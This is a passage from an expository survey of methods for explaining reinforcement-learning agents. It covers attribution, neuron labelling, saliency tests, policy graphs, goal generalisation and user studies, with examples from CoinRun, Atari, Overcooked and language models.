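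Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE can also be unreliable, because t-SNE starts from a random arrangement and can produce different layouts of the same data. Zhang and colleagues mapped about 25,000 states from the Procgen game CoinRun. The layout changed drastically when they removed half of the states, and again when they changed the random seed. t-SNE also split single clusters found by their own method into many small islands, so the number of islands on a t-SNE map is not a reliable count of groups.

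Their own map didn't change in either test, but this is limited evidence of stability because the component that produces the map is a fixed function after training, so it always puts the same state in the same place. The clusters could still differ if they retrained the agent.

A map of activations can also lead people to a wrong theory about the network. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) used UMAP to plot the activations of an agent that swings a pole upright on a moving cart and then balances it. The points followed one path during the swing-up and jumped to another as the agent steadied the pole. During balancing, they alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. These two paths merged when the cart and pole were almost still.

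Meyes and colleagues were surprised that such similar states could have such different activations, and suggested that the same state may produce different activations depending on when it occurs. This can't be right for their network, which has no memory and always gives the same activations for the same input. Either the states on the two paths differ in some small way that changes the network's activations, such as the direction the pole is falling, or UMAP has exaggerated the distance between their activations. Measuring distances among the 400 original activations would help decide between these explanations.

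The simplest check is to repeat the analysis. Researchers can rerun the clustering with other random seeds and count how many pairs of states stay in the same cluster, then train new agents and see whether similar groups appear. They can also fit the clusters on some episodes and test whether they predict the next actions or the outcome in others. The clusters should predict better than clusters of the agent's raw inputs. Otherwise, there was no need to analyse the network's internals.

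Groups that pass these checks are stable, but the network might not use the differences between them. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the network.

### From attribution to edits in CoinRun

Researchers did this in 2020 with an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. At each step, the network took one small image as input and output a value estimate and probabilities for nine actions. Only the coin earned a reward, so the value was roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing the level.

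The researchers worked with the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Such a layer has channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in the image. They analysed it as follows:

1. Collect a few thousand images from the agent's games.
2. Use integrated gradients, with zero activations as the baseline, to divide the value estimate among the channels and positions.
3. Apply non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the attributions as mixtures of a few recurring combinations of channels.
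4. For each combination, look at the patches of the images where it is strongest, and name it after what they show.

The features included buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. An object had positive attribution if it raised the agent's estimated chance of success, and negative attribution if it lowered it. When only a few features were allowed, factorising the attributions picked out more important objects than factorising the activations, which also respond to things that don't affect this estimate.

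The agent failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory, jumped towards the buzzsaw. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. Because the researchers picked these cases by hand, the cases do not show how common each kind of failure is.

They also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent expected, as the incongruity measure in the IxDRL toolkit does, and used attribution to explain the network's errors at those moments. At one, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network had mistaken the agent's own crouching character for a buzzsaw.

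To test their labels, the researchers edited the network. If v is the direction of a feature in the layer's activations, the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes that direction and leaves the others unchanged. Multiplying the next layer's weights by P stops the feature from having any effect further on. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by what killed it.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
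|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each label correctly predicted what would kill the edited agent, which is strong evidence that the labels are accurate. The edits also show that the features affect the agent's actions, although the researchers found these features by studying the value estimate.

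The last row shows that the buzzsaw label is incomplete. Removing the feature caused only 39% as many extra deaths as making buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The second edit was also less precise than the first. Deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

### Do varied levels make features readable?

The same researchers found readable features only in agents trained on many game levels. They proposed the diversity hypothesis, that features tend to be readable at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data varies enough at that level of abstraction. An agent can memorise a few game levels, but if it keeps meeting new ones, it needs features that work in all of them, such as a buzzsaw detector.

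They trained two agents for each number of levels, and two researchers independently judged how many of eight features in each agent made sense. These are the averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

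An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained, using irrelevant objects in the background. But the readability ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also guess from the graphs whether an agent had seen few levels, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. They call the hypothesis highly unproven, which seems fair, although the rise in readable features between 1,000 and 30,000 levels is too large for noisy ratings alone to explain.

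CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. As the hypothesis predicts, only the layer that locates objects was easy to interpret. Another technique, which draws a neuron's ideal input, still did not work when the researchers tried to add visual variety, for example by generating new images for the objects, so they think the hypothesis may need refining.

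Even readable features can have attributions with surprising signs when cues are correlated. In CoinRun, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. This is the researchers' best guess for why harmful objects sometimes received positive attribution. Similarly, a corridor agent with weights (5, −1) behaves in training exactly like the gap agent, yet attribution shows the warning light discouraging it from jumping. The attribution is correct, since a false alarm would make this agent less likely to jump.

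### What agents attend to as they learn

Beylier and colleagues computed their profiles of each object's relevance at many points in training. They used the same states each time, a control that the glider study lacked.

In Breakout, agents trained with each of four algorithms first showed relevance moving from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before scores improved noticeably. Later, the bricks regained about 60% of the relevance in agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. QR-DQN reached about the same score as A2C and PPO, so comparing scores alone would not have shown this difference.

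Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall did not affect any of the agents. The profiles had therefore identified a real weakness. The main pattern also appeared with three other attribution methods.

A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. Agents gave most relevance to the rewarded ball but some to the other. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually went for the one with more relevance, even after the balls swapped colours. The agents also sometimes played the unrewarded ball, as their profiles had suggested they might.

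The third experiment is less convincing. Agents controlled a simulated arm that had to press the button matching a colour on a screen. The buttons never moved, and the agents relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision. Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with the buttons moved at random. The new agents gave the buttons significantly more relevance (p = 0.009), which the researchers take as support for the idea that the original agents had overfitted to fixed positions. But the new agents scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for the original agents, so they had barely learned the task. Moving the buttons for the original agents would test the idea more directly.

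### Labelling neurons and switching them off

A profile adds up the relevance of many neurons and doesn't show what any one of them does. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, labelled single neurons in DQN agents for the card game blackjack and for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. For LunarLander they divided each continuous state variable into four intervals, with the borders where the agent's value estimate changes most. They then searched for a formula of up to five terms, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that is true in the states where a neuron is active. The score is the Jaccard similarity:

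J = (states where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

One LunarLander neuron scored 0.984 with "left leg touching and right leg touching", so it is in effect a detector for having landed. Another scored 0.999 with a formula covering being high up, moving quickly sideways, or being in the air with certain other movements. This score is harder to interpret because a formula that is always true scores 0.95 for any neuron active in 95% of states, so each score should be compared with how often the neuron is active. The labels also fitted less well in wider networks that played equally well, which is discouraging for larger agents.

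A neuron's label describes when it is active, and its outgoing weights show how it affects the choice of action. In blackjack, neuron 28 is active mainly when the player's total is 17 to 21, and its outgoing weights are 0.37 for sticking and 0.16 for taking another card. With a total of 20, its activation is 2.04, so it raises the score for sticking relative to the score for taking another card by 2.04 × (0.37 − 0.16), or about 0.43. This is the neuron's activation times the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

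Jiang and colleagues tested neuron labels by changing the state. When they reduced the player's total from 20 to 14, neuron 28 switched off and the agent took another card instead of sticking. When they moved the lander from the right of the landing pad to the left, a neuron labelled "right side" switched off and the agent fired a different engine. They report four such cases and conclude that the labels are causal. The tests show that the neurons respond to the stated conditions, but not that the neurons cause the actions. Any competent player treats 14 differently from 20, and changing the total alters many other neurons too. A better test would keep the total at 20 and set only neuron 28 to zero.

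Meyes and colleagues used this kind of test on blocks of neurons, setting 5% to 90% of a layer to zero in agents with 400 neurons in the first hidden layer and 300 in the second. Removing 30% of the first layer usually harmed agents that had to swing a pole or pendulum upright, but had no effect on one that only had to keep a pole balanced. Removing 30% of the second layer did the most damage in the two tasks with a cart. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second represents the control of the cart.

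In the cart-pole swing-up task, removing neurons 100–119 or 270–289 of the first layer made the agent fail, while removing almost any other block of 20 made little difference. Some larger removals increased the reward. The blocks are arbitrary, because neighbouring neurons in such a layer have no special connection. The experiments also used only one agent per task, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion, and the results may not hold for other networks, as acknowledged in the paper.

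Neurons whose removal has no effect may still have a role that other neurons can take over, as in the corridor agent that needs only one of its two cues.

Switching off a neuron distinguishes the two original corridor agents in training states. With n1 set to zero at a lit gap, the gap agent's chance of jumping falls from 0.88 to 0.12, while the light agent's stays at 0.88. But this doesn't show what n1 detects. In training, n1 is active exactly when g = 1 and exactly when p = 1, so both labels have a perfect Jaccard similarity. Changing the state, as Jiang and colleagues do, separates the two labels, because n1 stays active at an unlit gap. An engineer needs to change the state to find out what a neuron responds to, and switch the neuron off to find out whether it affects the agent's actions.

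### Recordings with and without the network

Researchers can also group behaviour without hidden activations. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* groups it from rollouts alone, which works even if the agent's owner won't share the network. Sequeira and colleagues used the network's outputs to group behaviour in StarCraft battles.

Most of the groups found from activations alone can also be seen in the agent's behaviour. A viewer can see a ninja jumping, and a plot of the glider's direction shows whether it is flying into the wind. The activations might still show that the network divides up the behaviour in an unexpected place, as with the wall and the mushroom, but a viewer would have suspected the same thing from watching the ninja pace on its ledge. None of these results shows that grouping by activations works better than grouping by states and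 actions.

Gradient and relevance methods have been more successful. The false coin in CoinRun changed the value estimate for a single step but did not affect the agent's actions, so no analysis of the agent's movements could have found this error. In Breakout, the profiles pointed to the bricks while the agents were still playing well. An engineer with only recordings could run the same recolouring test, but would first have to guess which objects on the screen to recolour.

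## How can an explanation of a policy be tested?

Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout to check their relevance profiles against the agents' behaviour. Nobody knows the true explanation for an agent's actions, so the researchers had no equivalent of the labels used to check a classifier's answers.

Researchers can test an explanation by checking what it implies. They can use it to predict the agent's actions in new states, or change a cue the agent supposedly relies on and see whether the agent responds. They can apply the explanation method to agents whose goal or flaw they chose, and check whether it finds that goal or flaw. They can also give people the explanation and count how many questions about the agent they answer correctly. A wrong explanation can pass any of these tests if researchers choose the states or agents badly.

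### Predicting the next action

Anyone can run a distilled program in a new state and compare its action with the network's, which is how researchers measure the fidelity of programs. A heat map has no action to compare. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by converting attributions into a predicted action for a DQN agent:

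1. For every action, compute how much each feature of the state contributes to that action's Q-value.
2. Assign each feature to the action it contributes to most. In Pac-Man, food to the north would probably count as a vote for going north, and a ghost in the same place as a vote for going the other way.
3. Measure how far each feature is from the agent. In Pac-Man this is the number of horizontal and vertical steps, and in Breakout it is one plus the number of bricks in between.
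4. Count the votes of all features within a chosen distance, and predict the action with the most votes. A smoother version counts every feature but weights its vote by distance.

The agreement score is the fraction of states in which this prediction matches the action with the highest Q-value. On several Atari games, attributions from altering a feature and measuring the change in output gave better reconstructions than the alternatives, including gradients. They also agreed with the network more often than an earlier attention-based method.

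Agreement scores have an advantage over inspecting maps because they do not depend on the observer. But they measure the whole procedure, so a low score may result from the voting rule. For example, separate votes cannot express that two cues matter only in combination.

Chen and colleagues introduced the distance rule because some maps gave high scores to food and ghosts far from Pac-Man, which conflicts with what people know about the game. But if the network does react to distant ghosts, ignoring them makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

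Like fidelity, agreement can't distinguish the corridor agents while the light works, because an explanation based on the gap and one based on the light both reconstruct a jump at every lit gap.

### Predicting an outcome several steps ahead

The explanation "It went up to deliver the soup" implies that the agent should deliver the soup several steps later. *Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations of this kind from recordings alone and calculates how often they should come true.

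A person chooses readable statements about the state, such as "the agent is holding soup". Each combination of true and false values for these statements is a node in a graph. Counts from the recordings give P(s), how often the agent is at node s, and P(s′, a | s), how often it takes action a from s and arrives at s′.

The person also guesses some desires the agent may have. A desire d consists of certain nodes and the actions that fulfil it there, such as pressing "interact" while holding soup in front of the serving counter. The intention I_d(s) is the probability, according to the graph, that an agent at s will fulfil d. The algorithm calculates it by adding up the probabilities of all paths from s that end in fulfilment.

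Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute an intention to the agent only if I_d(s) reaches a threshold C. If A is the set of nodes with at least one attributed intention, the two main measures are

interpretability = Σ_{s in A} P(s)

reliability = Σ_{s in A} P(s)·max_d I_d(s) / interpretability

Interpretability is the proportion of time when the graph contains a reason for the agent's behaviour. Reliability is how likely the agent is to do what that reason implies. Suppose an agent spends 6% of its time at nodes where its strongest intention is 0.9, 4% where it is 0.6, and the rest where it is below 0.3. With a threshold of C = 0.5, interpretability is 0.10 and reliability is 0.78. Raising C to 0.7 lowers interpretability to 0.06 and raises reliability to 0.90.

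One test used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup together, with 1,500 recorded episodes for each graph. In the simplest kitchen, with C = 0.5, reliability was very high for all the agents, but interpretability was only about 15%. The graphs seldom provided a reason for an agent's behaviour, but the reasons they did provide were good. Adding more desires could raise interpretability.

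The measures also revealed a fault that was not apparent from the rewards. In a kitchen where the agents work in separate areas, one pair averaged 102 points per game, but an agent trained to imitate people did all the work. Its partner never reached a node where it could fulfil any of the desires.

Reliability has a weakness as a test because it is calculated from the graph's own probabilities, which assume that what happens next depends only on the current node. If one node contains two situations that the agent treats differently, the calculated intentions can be wrong. It would be safer to count how often the attributed intentions come true in recordings that were not used to build the graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues do something similar when they search recordings for stretches where an attributed intention goes unfulfilled, then use those stretches to revise the graph or find faults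 in the agent.

Even if an agent always fulfils the intention attributed to it, that intention may not show which cues the agent uses. A graph built from training episodes would attribute the same intentions to both corridor agents.

### Rare states that matter

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also give an example of how average scores can mislead. An agent faces a traffic light that is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%. It always goes forward on green and always turns left on yellow. On red it chooses at random among the three actions other than going forward. Going forward earns a positive reward on green and a negative one on red, and no other action affects the reward.

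Suppose one graph separates only green lights from the other colours, and another separates only red. The red-only graph puts yellow and green in one node, where the agent turns left 90% of the time. It therefore implies that the agent usually turns left on green, although the agent never does. Because green is rare, this graph still has the lower average uncertainty about the agent's next action, a common measure of quality.

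One way to give more weight to important states is to use the graph to choose actions. At each step, the system samples an action from the graph's probabilities for the current node, and researchers compare the resulting reward with the original agent's. In the simplest kitchen, a graph that left out the other cook scored 61 points less than one of the original agents. A graph that included the other cook's position and what they were holding scored only 7 points less, although it left more uncertainty about the next step (2.21 bits against 1.98).

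Like any comparison of returns, this test can show that a graph misdescribes actions that affect the reward, but it cannot show that the graph gives the wrong reasons for those actions.

### Changing the scene

A prediction test can only use the states that researchers have. In an intervention, they create the states they need.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used interventions to test claims based on saliency maps. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims proposed explanations for the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with any further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show this to be false.

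One recommendation is to state every claim based on a saliency map in the same form, naming the salient objects, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and the behaviour that results. A researcher can then change the objects and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim implies.

Saliency methods change the image, usually by blurring or covering some pixels, which often produces an image that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead edited the game's internal state, using a version of the Atari games made for this purpose, so that the game rendered the new image itself. They tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map.

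The claim about Breakout was that agents learn to aim at tunnels. A player who knocks a tunnel through the bricks can send the ball behind the wall, where it scores quickly. Saliency maps often highlight such a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways, keeping the tunnel intact, and in another test also moved the ball and paddle. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so the highlighting depended on the tunnel's position.

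In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place on a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues tried four changes to the displayed score:

- fixing it for the whole game
- counting down from 3,000
- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps

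The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, and the size of the drop depended on the change. But the saliency of the score hardly differed from its saliency in the original game. Across the four changes, the correlation between the effect on reward and the effect on saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

The last claim, based on watching the saliency maps, was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. In 1,000 recorded frames, saliency had no consistent relationship with distance, which was enough on its own to reject the claim. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect.

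Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. That undersells the Amidar result.

In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, since the agent played worse when the score was wrong. But the map could not show how the score affected play, because a harmless change and a harmful one produced much the same map.

The Breakout result is also incomplete, because Atrey and colleagues measured how the maps changed but not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that aims only at tunnels on the right could produce the same maps. The claim would then be too general, but not baseless.

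Interventions can also change more than the researcher intends. For example, moving the player to a new position changes its distance from every enemy. If the agent then acts differently, any of those changes could be the reason.

Chen and colleagues cite this work as a reason to replace human judgement of maps with a score. Other researchers have kept the maps and added experiments. In editing the CoinRun network and recolouring the bricks in Breakout, they used attribution to identify a possible cause, then intervened to test it.

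### Defining a behaviour as a number

"The agent aims at tunnels" is hard to refute partly because nobody has specified what counts as aiming. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose to define a behaviour as a function from policies to numbers:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of all policies, and a larger m(π) means that policy π shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they take a fixed set of states in which another car is close ahead and define

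m(π) = average over these states of 1 − π(slow down | s)

A policy that always slows down scores 0, and one that never does scores 1. The measure m depends only on the policy's action probabilities in the chosen states, so computing it requires no new episodes. It also has a gradient with respect to the network's weights.

Rachum and colleagues want to explain patterns that no single action reveals. In one of their examples, a music service plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. Playing the song once is not odd, so explaining one choice would not reveal the problem.

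One example is an agent that drives on a simulated motorway. Early in training it learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane. Later it learned to drive faster, and crashed more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. This tendency was measured by averaging the probability of the fatal action across six states in which the agent had steered or accelerated into a crash. Choosing states where this agent had crashed partly guarantees it a high score. The measure is more informative when it tracks the same behaviour during training.

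A number like this does make some claims easier to refute. Suppose somebody claims that a corridor agent jumps because of the gap and not the light. A suitable measure is

m(π) = π(jump | gap, light off) − π(jump | no gap, light on)

The claim implies that m is positive. For the gap agent, m is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, but for the light agent it is −0.76, so calculating m is enough to refute the claim for the light agent. Comparing a lit gap with plain floor, however, gives 0.76 for both agents and so can't distinguish them. The definition requires people to specify which states they mean, but they still have to choose states in which the rival explanations differ.

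Choosing which states to include in a measure is harder in larger environments. Rachum and colleagues point out that one driver may begin to overtake 20 metres behind the next car and another at 10 metres, so a measure that uses only the 20-metre state would miss the second driver's overtaking. A policy may also act arbitrarily in states it never visits, and a measure that includes such states would count those actions.

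m does not explain anything by itself either. Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could explain a high value by finding the training experiences that raised it, dividing it among the features of the state, or finding the smallest change to the policy that would lower it. If several methods explained the same number, contradictions between their explanations would be easier to spot. The researchers have not yet implemented any of the three, so there is no evidence on whether the explanations are easier to refute in practice.

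### Agents whose goals are known

Researchers can also create an agent whose correct explanation they already know, and check whether an explanation method finds it. Examples include the tests with the fertiliser rule that INTERPRETER distilled, the Frogger agent that avoided water and the two corridor agents.

For a trained agent, however, the researcher knows only the reward, and the agent may have learned to pursue something else that happened to bring reward in training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how much an agent's goal can depend on its history.

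Brown and Young's agents move through small mazes, which they see as images. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and loses 0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents on one goal each. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

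Brown and Young tested all 108 agents in mazes that contained two objects, a situation the agents had never encountered. The 24 kinds of object, some with colours or shapes new to the agents, made 276 possible pairs. For each pair, an agent played 100 mazes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first.

Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to score every object for each agent, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, so the agents did not choose at random.

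The choices depended on more than the most recent goal:

- Agents generally cared more about an object's shape than its colour, and crosses had the strongest influence.
- Agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.
- If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature of the second goal.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In its simplest form, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises both values equally until the goal reaches a target value T:

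new value of each feature = old value + (T − current value of the goal) / 2

(The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect another.) With T = 4 and all values starting at zero, two different histories give these results:

| Training goals | Red | Cross | Plus | Red plus | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
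| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Both agents value a red plus at 4, so they pursue it equally well when it is the only object in the maze. The probability of choosing one object over another is σ of the difference in their values, if we ignore episodes where the agent reaches neither. Given a red plus and a red cross, the first agent chooses the plus with probability σ(2), or about 0.88. The second chooses the cross with probability σ(1), or about 0.73, even though its latest training rewarded only the plus.

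Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The full model predicted preferences better than a version that used only the last stage of training, but only slightly better than one that used both stages without their order. Preferences therefore depend a great deal on what an agent has trained on, and seem to depend less on the order. The study covers one network design and one training algorithm, with a single training run for each agent.

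These agents would make good test cases for explanation methods, although Brown and Young did not use them that way. A researcher could take two agents with the same final goal but different first goals, and let a method examine them only in mazes from the final stage. The researcher could then use the explanations to predict which objects each agent chooses in the 276 kinds of test maze, and compare the predictions with the known choices. If a method gave both agents the same explanation, its predictions would be wrong for at least one of them wherever their choices differ.

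The model of training history would be a demanding baseline, since it predicts an agent's choices without using the network's internals. An explanation of the network should predict those choices more accurately.

Such a test would still not show that an explanation correctly describes how the network works, because the known answers cover the agent's choices, not the calculations behind them. It would also be easier than explaining most real agents, because the researcher knows in advance that colour and shape are the likely cues in these mazes.

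### Can people give the right answer?

An explanation that passes all these tests is still of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this with four agents that played Ms. Pac-Man for different rewards:

- 1 for each dot eaten
- 1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten
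- 0.5 for each step survived
- −0.5 for each step survived, which encourages the agent to lose a life quickly

In one study, 100 participants saw a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of four goals the agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

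| What participants saw | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent's play after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| A graph and text showing the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| A sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
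| A saliency map made with SARFA, a method designed for reinforcement learning | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for every goal, with success rates from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. The graph of expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people needed only to notice the sign. The description of the next action did best for the agent whose goal was to survive, at 46.5%, but people often chose survival whichever agent they saw.

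With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen a network uses for a given goal differ from the parts people consider important. If so, people would misread even a correct map.

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those answers were right, compared with 35% of all answers. For the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones. But for descriptions of the next action, only 21% of the "very confident" answers were right.

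People's ratings of whole methods were also a poor guide to how accurately they answered questions. They felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, but answered far fewer questions correctly with the descriptions. They rated the graphs of expected rewards lowest, but their accuracy with the graphs was the second highest.

The study is good evidence against relying on confidence or ratings, but weaker evidence about the methods themselves. The most successful explanation was a recording of the agent playing, and no group watched ordinary recordings, so the study does not show that any explanation is better than watching the agent. A saliency map or a description of one action also contains little information about a long-term goal. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, that the survey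 had no attention checks after the introduction, and that it asked only four questions per method. The participants were members of the public, while the task represents debugging, which engineers usually do.

Goal identification is one of several tests that Gyevnar and Towers proposed earlier in 2025, in a paper on objective metrics for human studies in explainable reinforcement learning. They propose judging an explanation by how well people perform with it on a task that has a right answer, instead of by how much they like it. They did not run a survey themselves. Rachum and colleagues recommend the same approach for comparing explanations as different as a heat map and a paragraph of text.

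Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object to treating user studies as the only proper test, because the results may not carry over to other agents, tasks or groups of people. A low score in such a study can mean either that the explanation is false or that people can't use it.

### Switching off the light

In the corridor, one test is enough: at an unlit gap, the gap agent usually jumps and the light agent usually walks.

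Moving the gap instead would not reveal the difference between the agents. If an engineer edits the game's state and lets the game redraw the scene, as Atrey and colleagues did, the light comes on at the new gap and both agents jump. To separate the cues, the engineer has to break the rule that links the light to the gap, which produces a scene that would never occur in the unaltered corridor.

A tester would think of switching off the light only if they already suspected that it mattered. Input attributions or changing the inputs one at a time could raise that suspicion. Neither works if the light is missing from the list of inputs, for example because it is a few unlabelled pixels in a camera image.

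## Do the methods carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

The corridor has only two cues, a gap and a light, but for a language model any phrase in a long text could be the cue, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then often train it further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers. The usual definitions still apply, so the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability for every possible next token. If the model works as an agent, some of its tokens form tool calls, which are requests to run a program or send a message, and the tool's output is added to the text.

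Episodes can be very long, and the reward may come only at the end, so few individual tokens are worth explaining. The same network also solves equations, writes code and holds conversations, and a neuron's role may differ between these tasks.

### Tracing a correct answer back to neurons

Activation times gradient needs an output that has a gradient. The score of the next token has one, but it reveals little about whether the final answer will be right. Correctness has no gradient of its own, because a checker outside the network simply awards 1 or 0. Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG), which *From Outcome to Representation* introduced in February 2026, gets round this with the policy gradient, a formula that many training algorithms use to update a network's weights. IPG keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the activations instead:

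∂J/∂h_i = E[ Σ_t A_t · ∂ log π(a_t | s_t) / ∂h_{t,i} ]

J is the expected reward, h_{t,i} is the activation of neuron i when the model generates token t, and A_t is the advantage. Without A_t, the average would be zero, because the gradient of the log-probability of a policy's own actions averages to zero.

To estimate the advantage, the model writes a few answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in five is right, it gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. A neuron scores highly if raising its activation would make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

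IPG then applies integrated gradients, with zero activations as the baseline. It sums the results over all tokens, averages them over a set of questions and keeps the neurons with the highest scores.

Suppose the gap agent stands at a lit gap, where jumping leads to a return of 10 and walking to −10. Switching on its gap detector raises its chance of jumping from 0.12 to 0.88, and its expected return from −7.6 to 7.6. The gap detector therefore scores 15.2 and the light detector 0. The scores are reversed for the light agent, so IPG, like activation times gradient, can distinguish the two agents using only training states. In a language model the scores are more approximate, because an exact calculation would need new answers from the altered network at every point along the path, and IPG is designed to avoid those extra runs.

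The researchers tested the scores by changing the network. One test used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, one high-scoring feature was most active during arithmetic and another when the model introduced its first step. Setting the top features to zero cut accuracy on a set of competition problems from 63.0% to 28.8%, while removing random features cut it only to 59.8%. On a test of general instructions, removing the top features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, a smaller drop than random removals caused. The damage was largely confined to mathematics, which is the best evidence that the scores identify something real.

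Amplifying neurons had smaller effects. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Original | Random neurons amplified | IPG neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 82.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen, competition problems | 63.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen, AIME (harder competition) | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen, graduate-level science | 24.8 | 26.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
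| Llama 3.1 8B, competition problems | 41.8 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, graduate-level science | 23.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so Qwen's rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of three correct answers, and using random neurons instead gave a gain of two. On the science questions, random neurons helped Llama slightly more than the neurons IPG selected did.

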